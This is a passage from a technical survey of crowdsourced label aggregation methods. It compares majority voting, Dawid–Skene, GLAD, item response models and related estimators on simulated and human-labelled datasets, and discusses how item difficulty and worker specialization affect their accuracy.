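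Anyone who copies the formula from the literature should check the sign of the exponent, because Meir and colleagues print it as −d in the version of their study devoted to rankings. With φ = 0.5, that would make the complete reversal the most likely answer, at 38%, and the true order the least likely, at 4.8%. The sign is a mistake, since they also say that workers with a low φ make few errors, and their example data are consistent with this. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) writes the same distribution with a probability that falls with distance as e^(−βd), and *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) also has a positive exponent on a parameter between 0 and 1. β equals −ln φ, which is the oracle's weight for the worker.

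The early version has the right exponent but inverts the conversion from the pairwise error rate f to φ. It uses φ = (1 − f)/f, while the ranking version correctly uses φ = f/(1 − f). With the inverted formula, a worker who reverses 10% of pairs would get φ = 9 instead of 0.11 and would usually return the order backwards.

Discarding the contradictory sets from the first ranking model leaves exactly the Mallows distribution, but it changes the error rates. *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) quotes a formula in which a Mallows worker's chance of ordering a pair correctly depends on how far apart the two alternatives are. With φ = 0.5, the chance is 67% for neighbours and 89% for the first and last of five, whereas in the first model it would be 67% for both. Average proximity's straight-line formula assumes equal error rates for all pairs, so tests on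 Mallows data fall slightly outside the method's theory.

Kemeny's rule suits Mallows data best because it returns the most likely true order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) ranks AI agents by treating each task as a voter. In its simulations, Kemeny's ranking matched the true order on every instance with φ = 0.3 and reversed about 1% of pairs on average with φ = 0.6.

### Choosing the crowd

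The population decides how much there is to gain from weighting. Meir and colleagues use two, with these settings in the early version:

| Kind of answer | Truncated normal population | Hammer-spammer population (20% hammers, 80% spammers) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: error rate | mean 0.35, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.20 and 0.52 |
| Four options: error rate | mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.10 | not stated separately |
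| Numbers: error variance | mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.2 and 1 |
| Rankings: φ | mean 0.65 or 0.85, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.30 and 0.99 |

In a normal population, reliability varies smoothly and most workers are near the middle. On yes/no questions, about one worker in six is less accurate than a coin toss. The hammer-spammer population mixes a few good workers with many whose answers are nearly worthless. On yes/no questions, these spammers do slightly worse than random guessing.

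The potential gain is large in the second case. In a yes/no crowd of exactly six hammers and 24 spammers, by a rough calculation, majority voting is right on 69% of items and an oracle that knows who the hammers are is right on about 95%. However, the average error rate is 45.6%, so the crowd's answers give an estimator little information. A hammer should disagree with the other workers on 47.4% of items and a spammer on 50.2%. Over 15 items, chance alone moves a worker's average distance by about 4 percentage points in a crowd of 12 and 2.4 points in a crowd of 30, so this 2.8-point difference is easy to miss.

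In the numerical population, workers' error variances come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. About 2.3% of draws fall below zero and have to be clipped, because a variance can't be negative. If clipping sets them to zero, about one in five panels of ten workers will include someone who is never wrong, and any method that identifies that worker will look excellent.

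A third kind of population includes adversarial workers, who are wrong more often than right. They lower the accuracy of majority voting and give an advantage to methods that can reverse a bad worker's answers. Meir and colleagues set negative weights to zero in all their algorithms, so none of the algorithms they tested could reverse answers.

### Results for yes/no items

The early version reports the share of the oracle gap for 15 items that every worker answers. Negative shares are worse than majority voting:

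| Method | Normal, 12 workers | Normal, 30 workers | Hammer-spammer, 12 workers | Hammer-spammer, 30 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reweighting against the majority vote | 24% | 38% | 4% | 9% |
| Average proximity | 36% | 64% | 6% | 18% |
| Iterative average proximity | 42% | 71% | 10% | 28% |
| The same, leaving out the item being decided | 38% | 72% | 8% | 29% |
| Dawid–Skene | 37% | 70% | 7% | 25% |
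| Spectral method | 31% | 65% | 5% | 24% |
| Belief propagation | −77% | 26% | −29% | −22% |

With 30 workers whose reliability is normally distributed, several methods recover around 70% of the oracle's gain. With 12 workers and 80% spammers, the best method recovers about 10%, although knowing the reliabilities should help most in this crowd.

Part of that shortfall arises because this oracle's weights depend on the true answers. A spammer who is right 48% of the time gets ten or more of 15 items right about 12% of the time. On average, nearly three of the 24 spammers will do so by luck, and this oracle gives them substantial weight. The low percentages in the hammer-spammer columns therefore understate how close the estimators come to an oracle that knows only the true reliabilities.

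Meir and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that their methods beat Dawid–Skene on data from the model for which Dawid–Skene has guarantees. The margin is small, 71% against 70% in the normal crowd of 30, and the guarantees concern large datasets. Fifteen answers per worker are very few for learning error rates. Average proximity underestimates the differences between workers, but this does little harm when the differences are so hard to measure.

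Belief propagation makes more mistakes than majority voting in three of the four crowds. Karger and colleagues' limit doesn't predict this. In the normal population, the average of (2p − 1)² is about 0.18, so with 12 workers the limit's formula gives 11 × 14 × 0.18² = 5, well above the required 1. But the limit applies to huge crowds in which each worker answers a small random selection of items. Here, every worker answers every item, so the influence of a worker's mistake quickly returns to that worker through the other workers' ratings. Meir and colleagues also tried the random starting ratings that the algorithm's inventors suggest, which made the results worse, so the table shows the more favourable version.

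The 2023 version adds a second set of yes/no simulations, with ten workers and 15 items, scored by the formula that leaves out the oracle. In a hammer-spammer crowd, Meir and colleagues report −24% for the best methods, or about 39% fewer mistakes than majority voting. Closing a tenth of the oracle gap, as in the early version, can remove at most a tenth of the mistakes, so the two crowds must have had different settings, even though both contain 20% hammers. In the normal population, the best methods score −9%, or about 17% fewer mistakes, and Dawid–Skene ties with two versions of average proximity.

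### Results for the other kinds of answer

For four-option items, the 2023 version again uses ten workers and 15 items. Iterative average proximity scores −41%, or roughly 58% fewer mistakes than majority voting, and plain average proximity scores −33%, or about half as many mistakes. CRH, a general-purpose iterative weighting method, scores −18%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the four-option crowd in the early version's table, where the average worker is right 30% of the time and a guesser would be right 25% of the time. No weighting could halve majority voting's mistakes with ten such workers, so the 2023 crowd was probably more accurate. Whatever its settings, the simulation uses the one-coin model, which helps proximity because workers who agree are seldom both wrong.

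Numerical answers give estimators much more information. In the early version, with 15 items, the shares of the oracle gap are:

| Method | Normal, 10 workers | Normal, 20 workers | Hammer-spammer, 10 workers | Hammer-spammer, 20 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proximity, cautious version | 74% | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Average proximity, maximum-likelihood version | 73% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
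| CRH | 45% | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Multidimensional annotation scaling | −83% | −6% | −66% | −3% |

Fifteen numerical answers reveal more about a worker than fifteen yes/no answers, because they show how far off the worker tends to be and not only whether each answer is right. If the truth were known, a worker's error variance could be estimated from them with a standard error of about 37%, which is enough to tell a hammer (variance 0.2) from a spammer (variance 1). The plain mean is also a better first guess than a majority vote in a crowd full of spammers, since independent errors average out.

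Here the estimators match the process that generates the data as closely as they can. The cautious version is identical to weighting workers by their distance from the plain mean, and the maximum-likelihood version follows, apart from one simplification, from the same Gaussian model that produced the data. In the 2023 version, Meir and colleagues find that the variant derived from this model beats every rival on Gaussian data, with −41% against −27% for the next best outside method. They also find that, with five workers, the cautious version does better when there are few items, while the maximum-likelihood version approaches the oracle as the number of items grows.

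Changing the distance measure reverses the ranking of the two scoring methods. When the early version measures error by absolute distance and combines answers with the median, average proximity recovers only 25% to 35% of the gap, while scoring workers by their distance from the median recovers 54% to 78%. This is probably because the other workers' noise no longer subtracts out. In the hammer-spammer population, a hammer's average absolute distance from the others is about 0.80 and a spammer's is 1.08. Weighting each worker by the inverse of that distance makes a hammer count 1.35 times as much as a spammer, but the oracle's weights for a weighted mean differ by a factor of five.

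For rankings, the 2023 version simulates ten workers who each rank four alternatives. Its scores depend on the voting rule. Borda's rule gives points for every place, plurality counts only first places, and Copeland's rule counts how many other alternatives each one beats in a head-to-head majority. Negative scores are improvements on the same rule without weights:

| Crowd and rule | Average proximity | Iterative average proximity | TOP2 |
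|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer-spammer, Borda | −4% | −10% | −24% |
| Normal, Borda | −4% | −6% | +6% |
| Normal, plurality | −4% | −5% | −2% |
| Normal, Copeland | −27% | −29% | −37% |

Like other methods in its family, TOP2 looks for a small core of workers who resemble one another. The hammer-spammer crowd has such a core by construction, and there TOP2 removes about 39% of the reversed pairs under Borda's rule. A hammer with φ = 0.3 ranks four alternatives perfectly 39% of the time and a spammer about 4%, so two identical rankings are good evidence of two hammers. In the normal crowd, which has no core, TOP2 does worse than the unweighted rule.

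Ties probably explain part of the large gains under Copeland's rule. If ten equal voters each put two neighbouring alternatives in the right order 61% of the time (the rate for φ = 0.65), they split five to five on about 20% of such pairs. Even crude weights break these ties, usually in the right direction.

The early version also simulates rankings of seven alternatives and measures the distance between workers in three ways. Weighting helps with all three, but most with the Kendall tau distance, which is also the distance used in the Mallows model that generated the data.

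### Twelve annotators and a weight that saturates

All these panels have few items and many workers. Beskorovainyi simulated the opposite case, with 1,500 yes/no items and 12 annotators. The simulation tests a rule used in a working system that sorts receipt items into price-index categories. Five annotators are experts (85% to 97% accurate), five are mediocre (58% to 72%) and two are adversarial (35% to 50%). Three, five or seven randomly chosen annotators vote on each item. Each result is an average over 60 runs.

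The rule in question keeps one running weight per annotator. Everybody starts at 1. After each item, annotators who voted with the weighted majority gain 0.1, up to a maximum of 2, and those who voted against it lose 0.1, down to 0. The operators of the system wanted a single score per person that they could audit. The simulation compares this rule with majority voting and Dawid–Skene, in the original population and two variations:

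| Population | Votes per item | Majority voting | Moving weight | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| | 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| | 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Adversaries replaced by mediocre annotators | 3 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| | 5 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| | 7 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| Original, with class-dependent errors | 3 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
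| | 5 | 84.1% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
| | 7 | 86.8% | 88.4% | 97.5% |

The moving weight barely beats majority voting and often equals it. Dawid–Skene beats majority voting by 6 to 7 percentage points in the original population, by about 3 without adversaries, and by about 9 to 11 when annotators make more mistakes on items whose true answer is yes than on those whose true answer is no.

The moving weight fails because it rises to its maximum for almost everyone. A weight that goes up more often than down drifts upwards until it reaches the limit of 2, then stays close to it. An annotator who agrees with the result 70% of the time gains 0.04 per vote on average, so the weight takes about 25 votes to rise from 1 to 2, and each annotator in this simulation casts between 375 and 875 votes. The average weight settles at about 1.93 for someone who agrees 70% of the time and 1.99 for someone who agrees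 90% of the time, whereas the log-odds weights for those accuracies are 0.85 and 2.20. Beskorovainyi reports a median final weight of 2.0 for both experts and mediocre annotators.

With three votes per item, even adversarial annotators end with a median weight of 1.9, because the rule scores them against a result that includes their own vote as one of the three. An annotator who is right only 42.5% of the time disagrees with a three-person majority only when both of the others vote the other way, so this annotator agrees with the result about 65% of the time. The rate falls to about 56% with five votes and 51% with seven. Once an adversary's weight drops, their vote influences the result less, which lowers the weight further. The rule's small gain comes from this feedback, which brings the median adversarial weight down to 1.4 with five votes and 0.4 with seven. Without adversaries, all the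 weights end up near 2 and the rule amounts to majority voting.

Dawid–Skene goes over all the answers repeatedly, while the moving weight processes each item once, in order of arrival. That advantage could have explained the gap without any saturation, so Beskorovainyi gave the moving-weight rule two, five and twenty passes. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.11 percentage points. He recommends a weight that doesn't saturate, such as the log-odds, or an estimator like Dawid–Skene.

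The simulation has no oracle, but a rough one can be calculated by giving every annotator the midpoint accuracy of their group. With three votes per item, majority voting then scores 81.4%, close to the simulated 81.2%, and oracle weighting scores about 88.5%. The true oracle would do slightly better, since accuracies also vary within the groups. Dawid–Skene's 88.2% closes most of the gap between majority voting and the oracle, compared with 7% to 70% of the gap in the yes/no panels of Meir and colleagues. The main difference is that each worker gives hundreds of answers in this simulation but only 15 in those panels. The simulated data also meet all the method's assumptions, because the annotators err independently of one another and every item is equally hard.

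Beskorovainyi also trained text classifiers on the merged labels and tested them on correct labels. A classifier based on short character sequences scored an F1 of 0.956 after training on majority-vote labels with three votes per item, 0.956 with the moving weight and 0.973 with Dawid–Skene. With correct training labels it scored 0.997. A simpler classifier based on whole words reached only 0.966 even with correct labels, and the choice of merging rule changed its score by less than 0.01.

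## Simulating items of unequal difficulty

In the yes/no simulations so far, a worker's chance of being right may vary with the true answer but not with the item's difficulty. Real items differ in difficulty. Most people can see that an iPad Two and an iPhone 4 are different products, but it takes some knowledge to recognise that "iPad Two" and "iPad 2nd generation" are the same one. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, point out that often none of the hired workers can answer a question, so the replies are close to random.

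### Five workers and two kinds of item

Suppose five workers are each right 75% of the time on every yes/no item. A majority vote among them is right on 89.6% of items. Now suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and each worker is right 95% of the time on easy items and 55% of the time on hard ones. Every worker's average is still 75%, but the majority is now right on 99.9% of the easy items and 59.3% of the hard ones, or 79.6% overall.

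Extra answers also help much less:

| Answers per item | All items equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 79.6% |
| 11 | 96.6% | 81.7% |

Seven answers per item are enough for 90% accuracy when all items are equally hard. With the mixture of easy and hard items, it takes about 70, because the majority is already right on the easy items and each extra answer to a hard item adds very little. Weighting the workers can't help either. All five are equally able on every item, so the oracle weights are equal and give the same result as majority voting.

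An organiser could instead collect more answers for the items that turn out to be hard. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) examines whether this helps. Earlier theoretical work, which assumed equally hard items, had found only a marginal gain, although this adaptive assignment seemed to work in practice. In the example, moving two answers from each easy item to a hard one raises accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.1%. If workers answered 65% of the hard items correctly, the same move would raise it from 88.2% to 89.6%.

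Difficulty also breaks conditional independence. If one of the five workers gets an item wrong, the item is probably hard, so a second worker gets it wrong 41% of the time instead of 25%. Estimators that rely on agreement then overrate every worker. Any two of these workers agree on 70.5% of items, which under the one-coin model implies an accuracy of 82% instead of the true 75%. A later section covers other reasons workers share mistakes.

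Overrating workers harms a weighted vote only if some are overrated more than others. Suppose two workers are equally skilled, but one gets 80% easy items and the other gets 80% hard items. Their accuracies are 87% and 63%, so an estimator that ignores difficulty gives the first worker a log-odds weight 3.6 times as large as the second's. This can't happen in Meir and colleagues' panels, where everybody answers every item, and random assignment makes it unlikely for workers who answer many items. The risk is greater where workers pick their own items.

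### GLAD

GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", gives each worker an ability q and each item an easiness d, which is always positive:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d × q))

A worker with ability 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with d = 2 and 55% of the time on one with d = 0.2. As d approaches zero, every worker's answers approach random guesses. A worker with ability 0 guesses on every item, and a worker with negative ability is wrong more often than right.

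In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues use EM to estimate the true labels, worker abilities and item easiness from the answers. The E-step is the same as in the Dawid–Skene model. Abilities and easiness can't be calculated from simple counts, so the M-step uses a numerical search to find the values that best fit the current label probabilities. Priors keep these values reasonable.

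Under GLAD, the log-odds of a correct answer are d × q, and these are the oracle's weights. Everyone who answers an item faces the same d, so it scales all the weights on that item equally and cannot change which answer wins, assuming that yes and no are equally common. To choose an answer, the oracle therefore needs to know the workers' abilities but not the items' difficulties. Difficulty still matters for how confident to be in that answer and for estimating the abilities, since a right answer to a very easy item is hardly evidence of skill.

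One of Whitehill and colleagues' simulations tests that second use. Fifty workers label 1,000 images, half easy and half hard, with these chances of being right:

| | Hard image | Easy image |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker | 95% | 100% |
| Bad worker | 54% | 100% |

Averaged over 20 runs, GLAD was wrong on 4.5% of images, Dawid and Skene's method on 8.4% and majority voting on 11.2%. The published ratio of good to bad workers is 25 to 1, but with 48 good workers majority voting would almost never be wrong. The errors make sense if the ratio is reversed, with about two good workers among the fifty.

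Dawid and Skene's method did worse than GLAD because of the easy images. They raise a bad worker's average accuracy to 77%, against 97.5% for a good one, so a good worker's log-odds weight is about three times a bad worker's. On the hard images, the only ones in doubt, it should be about 18 times as large. If exactly two workers were good, an oracle would mislabel about 1.5% of all images, so GLAD closes roughly 70% of the gap between majority voting and the oracle, and Dawid and Skene's method closes roughly 30%.

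The test favours GLAD, which can describe this crowd exactly by giving the easy images a very large d. Whitehill and colleagues' main simulation also favours GLAD, because it used GLAD's own formula to generate the answers of 4 to 20 workers to 2,000 images. GLAD beat majority voting there, most clearly with few workers.

They also tested GLAD on real answers. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers gave 3,572 judgements on whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, a distinction that even trained coders find hard. GLAD matched two experts' labels on 78.1% of the photographs and majority voting matched them on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. Zheng and colleagues' 2017 benchmark, covered in the next section, also includes GLAD.

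### Ability minus difficulty

Test designers had modelled difficulty long before crowdsourcing existed. In item response theory, the statistics of exams, the simplest model comes from Georg Rasch in 1960:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Under Rasch's model, a worker with ability 1 is right 88% of the time when the difficulty is −1, 55% when it is 0.8 and 12% when it is 3. A hard item can therefore mislead competent workers, as when people who know that Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's biggest city assume it is also the capital. Under GLAD, a hard item only reduces competent workers to guessing.

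This makes difficulty matter to the oracle, whose weight for each worker is now ability minus difficulty. Suppose three workers have abilities 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the two weaker ones contradict the strongest:

| Difficulty | Oracle weights | Oracle follows |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4, 2.5, 2.5 | the two weaker workers |
| 0 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | the strongest worker |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | the strongest worker |

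On the last item, agreement among the weaker workers counts as evidence against their answer. Acting on that would require great confidence in the estimated difficulty.

The two-parameter model multiplies the difference between worker ability and item difficulty by the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates able workers from the rest. The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate, below which no worker's accuracy can fall. On yes/no items that rate should be one half, which again rules out misleading items, on which workers do worse than chance.

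Shah and colleagues replace the formula with just three assumptions: some order of the workers from best to worst holds on every item, some order of the items from easiest to hardest holds for every worker, and no worker does worse than guessing. They prove that these looser assumptions add little to the error they can guarantee. That error is at most proportional to log²(number of items) ÷ (answers per item), and no method can do better than 1 ÷ (answers per item) in the worst case, even when every item is equally hard.

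This result is less useful to an organiser because nobody knows an efficient way to compute the estimate behind the guarantee, and because the error measure discounts mistakes on hard items. It weights each item by the crowd's average squared edge over guessing, so in the five-worker example a mistake on an easy item counts 81 times as much as one on a hard item. This is fair to methods that make mistakes no method could avoid, but it is a poor guide to how many labels will be wrong.

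### More numbers from the same answers

A model that includes item difficulty has to estimate at least one number for every item, and most items get few answers. On the full product dataset, a one-coin model fits 176 numbers, one accuracy per worker, with 142 answers for each. GLAD adds an easiness for every item, for a total of 8,491 numbers with about three answers for each, and the two-parameter model fits 16,806. Three yes/no answers to an item can only be unanimous or split two to one. A split may mean that the item is hard or that one worker is careless, and we can't tell which from that item's answers alone.

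Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, compared GLAD with other methods on 27 human datasets. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each true answer so that common answers don't dominate:

| Datasets | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, at least 10 answers per item | 0.801 | 0.851 | 0.813 |
| Yes/no, fewer than 5 answers per item | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.732 |
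| Multiple choice, at least 10 answers per item | 0.812 | 0.826 | 0.819 |
| Multiple choice, fewer than 5 answers per item | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.761 |

GLAD does worse than majority voting on the sparse yes/no data, as its number of parameters would suggest, but not on the sparse multiple-choice data. This is probably because agreement is stronger evidence that workers are right when they have several options to choose from. Each sparse group has only two or three datasets, so one unusual dataset could reverse either result. On the product data, GLAD found 52% of the matching pairs and majority voting found 61%, but GLAD had the better F1 score averaged over matches and non-matches (0.80 against 0.77) because it made fewer false matches.

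Singer and colleagues propose CC-Rasch, a model with a separate ability and difficulty for each true answer. They tested it on 3,000 simulated items, about one in eight of which had the rare answer. Each worker type had its own accuracy on rare and common items, and hard items lowered everyone's accuracy by a fixed amount. The simulation doesn't follow the CC-Rasch formula, so the test is stricter than GLAD's. As specialists in the rare answer became scarcer, the standard methods found fewer of the rare items, while CC-Rasch's recall held up better. On the real product pairs, CC-Rasch found 83% of the matches, but it also reported so many false matches that its averaged F1 score was 0.71, below majority voting's.

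### Workers with specialties

GLAD keeps the workers in the same order on every item, since the order would reverse only if easiness were negative, which the model forbids. Kim, Lee and Chung (2021), in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, give an example where no single ranking of the workers is right for every item. If the task is to say whether the athlete in a photograph has won an Olympic medal, someone who knows nothing about baseball may still be an expert on football.

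Their model assigns each item and each worker one of d types. A worker is right with probability p on items of the matching type and with a lower probability q, at least one half, on all others. If the types are equally common, every worker has the same average accuracy. A method that learns one weight per worker would then weight all workers equally, which is majority voting, however many answers it had. The oracle, which is given every type, gives a worker more weight on items of the matching type.

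*Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model* derives how many answers per item are enough to keep the error below a target α:

oracle: 2d × ln(1/α) ÷ [(2p − 1)² + (d − 1)(2q − 1)²]

majority voting: 2d² × ln(1/α) ÷ [(2p − 1) + (d − 1)(2q − 1)]²

With three types, p = 0.9 and a target of 1% errors, the formulas give:

| Accuracy outside the specialty (q) | Oracle | Majority voting |
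|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 130 |
| 60% | 39 | 58 |
| 70% | 29 | 33 |

When workers only guess outside their specialty, majority voting needs d times as many answers as the oracle. The oracle's advantage mostly disappears once workers are competent everywhere. The formulas come from the same kind of upper limit as Li and Yu's, so they overstate how many answers are really needed. With q = 50%, five workers whose specialty matches the item get over 99% of items right, and a random group of 15 contains about five such workers.

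An estimator has to infer the types, which the same work does by giving a first batch of items to every worker and grouping those who agree unusually often. For each later item, the algorithm finds the group whose votes are most lopsided, treats it as the matching group and gives it more weight. With three types, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, two workers of the same type agree on 61% of items, and two of different types agree on 50%. Telling such pairs apart with any confidence takes about 350 shared items, many more than most pairs on an open platform have.

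In simulations with three types, averaged over 30 runs, this approach made fewer errors than majority voting and several algorithms built for the one-coin model. The data came from the specialization model itself, so this result was likely. Kim and colleagues then collected real answers on Mechanical Turk about athletes from four sports and films from four genres. Workers' accuracy varied widely with the type of item, and their algorithms again beat those that assume a fixed ranking of workers. However, Kim and colleagues chose sports and genres because they are unusually clear-cut categories.

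### Hard items and biased raters in one simulation

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) use aggregation to compare AI systems in *STABLEVAL*. People rate each system's responses, an estimator infers which responses are good, and the system's score is the average of these results. Their simulation includes six systems whose true scores are known, so they can measure error as the squared difference between the estimated and true scores. They vary the share of hard items and the shares of adversarial, strict (rating too low) and lenient (rating too high) raters.

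They compare majority voting with Dawid and Skene's method and with their own estimator, posterior expected credit. It fits the same kind of confusion matrices but keeps the probabilities, so that a response with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.7 of a point. None of the three models difficulty. The mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, include:

| What varies | Share | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
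|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items | 0% | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| | 10% | 1.78 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| | 20% | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Adversarial raters | 0% | 2.02 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| | 40% | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |
| Strict raters | 0% | 1.93 | 1.31 | 1.79 |
| | 40% | 3.65 | 1.69 | 2.60 |
| Lenient raters | 0% | 1.77 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| | 40% | 4.44 | 1.87 | 2.86 |

Hard items shrink the advantage of Dawid and Skene's method over majority voting, while adversarial raters increase it. The method removes 67% of majority voting's error when there are no hard items, but only 40% when 20% of items are hard. For expected credit, the figure drops from 45% to 10%. Adding adversarial raters instead raises the figure for Dawid and Skene's method from 32% to 59%. Confusion matrices can describe bad raters, but hard items add mistakes that no rater's record explains. Bonagiri and colleagues don't state how much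 harder their hard items are, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other data.

Expected credit has a larger error than majority voting in six of the 24 settings, including the one with only three ratings per item (5.71 against 4.78), so the figures don't quite support their conclusion that it consistently improves on majority voting. All the methods put the systems in nearly the right order. Even with 40% adversarial raters, majority voting's ranking accuracy was 98.8%, against 99.7% for Dawid and Skene's method. The choice of estimator matters more when the systems are close in quality, where the figures are 96.9% and 97.6%.

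### Item response models on human answers

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether difficulty is worth modelling outside a simulation. It fits the one-, two- and three-parameter models to six human datasets without using the true answers. The fitting starts from majority voting and alternates between updating the labels and updating the abilities and difficulties. One version spreads a worker's mistakes evenly over the wrong options, and another adds a confusion matrix for each worker.

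The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the answer options, for the one-parameter versions and three baselines:

| Dataset | Answers per item | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | One-parameter | One-parameter with confusion matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Music genres | 4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
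| Does one sentence imply another? | 10 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.5 |

Most of the gain over majority voting comes from modelling the workers. On music genres, MACE, which only detects spammers and has no item difficulty, scores 79.8, better than any of the difficulty models. On the animals, chosen because each has a lookalike species, the large improvement comes from the confusion matrices. Comparing the last column with Dawid–Skene gives the cleanest check on difficulty, because both models have a confusion matrix per worker. The model with difficulty scores higher on five of the six datasets, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and the smallest gain is about one item. Some of these gains may come from the newer model's priors, which Dawid–Skene lacks.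 Extra parameters for discrimination and guessing made little difference, except on the sentence task, where the three-parameter model without confusion matrices reached 93.1.

Difficulty has more influence on confidence, as expected from GLAD's formula. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. GLAD has the best Brier score on three datasets. On the sentence task it scores 0.055, against 0.066 for Dawid–Skene and 0.069 for MACE. On CIFAR10N, GLAD and majority voting have the same F1 score to one decimal place, but GLAD's Brier score is 0.131 against 0.177 for majority voting. MACE achieves most of that improvement too (0.135), so difficulty accounts for very little of it on those photographs.

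Wullschleger and colleagues also compared the estimated traits with those from the same models fitted with the true answers. Abilities matched well on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which has three answers per item. Difficulties matched less well, discrimination worse, and guessing rates worst. Both fits use the same workers' answers, so any fluke in those answers affects both, and the match probably makes the method look more accurate than it is.

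Another test on the animal photographs replaced the answers of up to half the workers with random ones. Dawid and Skene's method did better than the item response models when few workers were random, and worse when many were. A worker's confusion matrix for 15 species has 210 free parameters, which are hard to estimate when many workers answer at random.

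## Tests on human answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions

A simulation needs a formula for how people go wrong. A human dataset needs only gold labels, because the mistakes are already in the answers. The best-known comparison of this kind is the 2017 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who ran 17 methods on five datasets. Four of the datasets have yes/no or multiple-choice items:

| Dataset | Options | Items | Gold labels | Answers per item | Workers | Average worker's accuracy |
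|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two product listings match? | 2 | 8,315 | 8,315 | 3 | 176 | 79% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 85 | 79% |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4 | 20,232 | 4,460 | 4.9 | 766 | 53% |
| How adult is a website? | 4 | 11,040 | 1,517 | 8.4 | 825 | 65% |

They collected the tweet answers themselves on Mechanical Turk, paying three cents for a batch of 20 tweets, and took the other datasets from earlier work. Fourteen of the methods can handle yes/no items and ten can handle multiple-choice items. They also ran the methods on random subsets of the answers to see the effect of redundancy. With all the answers, some of the accuracies were:

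| Method | Products | Products, F1 | Tweets | Relevance | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 89.7% | 59.1% | 93.3% | 54.2% | 36.04% |
| Dawid–Skene | 93.7% | 71.6% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 36.05% |
| Dawid–Skene with priors (Raykar and colleagues) | 93.7% | 71.5% | 96.0% | 61.6% | 36.29% |
| One accuracy per worker, fitted by EM (ZenCrowd) | 92.8% | 63.6% | 95.1% | 48.2% | 35.34% |
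| CATD | 92.7% | 65.9% | 95.5% | 45.3% | 36.23% |
| PM | 89.8% | 59.3% | 95.0% | 59.0% | 36.50% |
| GLAD | 92.2% | 60.2% | 95.2% | 53.6% | 36.47% |
| Belief propagation | 89.6% | 50.3% | 93.8% | – | – |

Dawid and Skene's method made 39% fewer mistakes than majority voting on the product pairs, 40% fewer on the tweets and 16% fewer on relevance. The two did equally well on the websites. No method was best on every dataset. All 13 weighted methods beat majority voting on the tweets, but only eight of 13 did so on the product pairs and six of nine on relevance.

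### Errors that depend on the true answer

On the product pairs, the four methods with an F1 score above 70% all model each worker with a confusion matrix. Zheng and colleagues explain that this helps because workers recognise most non-matches but miss many matches. A worker who spots one difference between two listings can safely answer no, but has to check every feature before answering yes.

Suppose a careful worker finds 70% of the matches and wrongly reports a match for only 1% of the other pairs. Two less careful workers each find half the matches and wrongly report one for 10% of the other pairs. If the careful worker says yes and the other two say no, the confusion matrices give a 75% probability of a match, even though only 12% of pairs match. A method that uses one accuracy per worker rates the careful worker at 96% and the other two at 85%. It answers no, because the two workers'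 combined odds are 33 to 1 and the careful worker's are 21 to 1. It therefore misses the likely match, although the two no answers are weak evidence against it, since those workers miss half of all matches.

Two other methods that also use confusion matrices did worse than majority voting on the product pairs, scoring 64.6% and 83.9%. They approximate the calculations by variational inference, which replaces a hard-to-compute probability distribution with a simpler one. On the tweets, with 20 answers per item, both matched Dawid and Skene's 96.0%.

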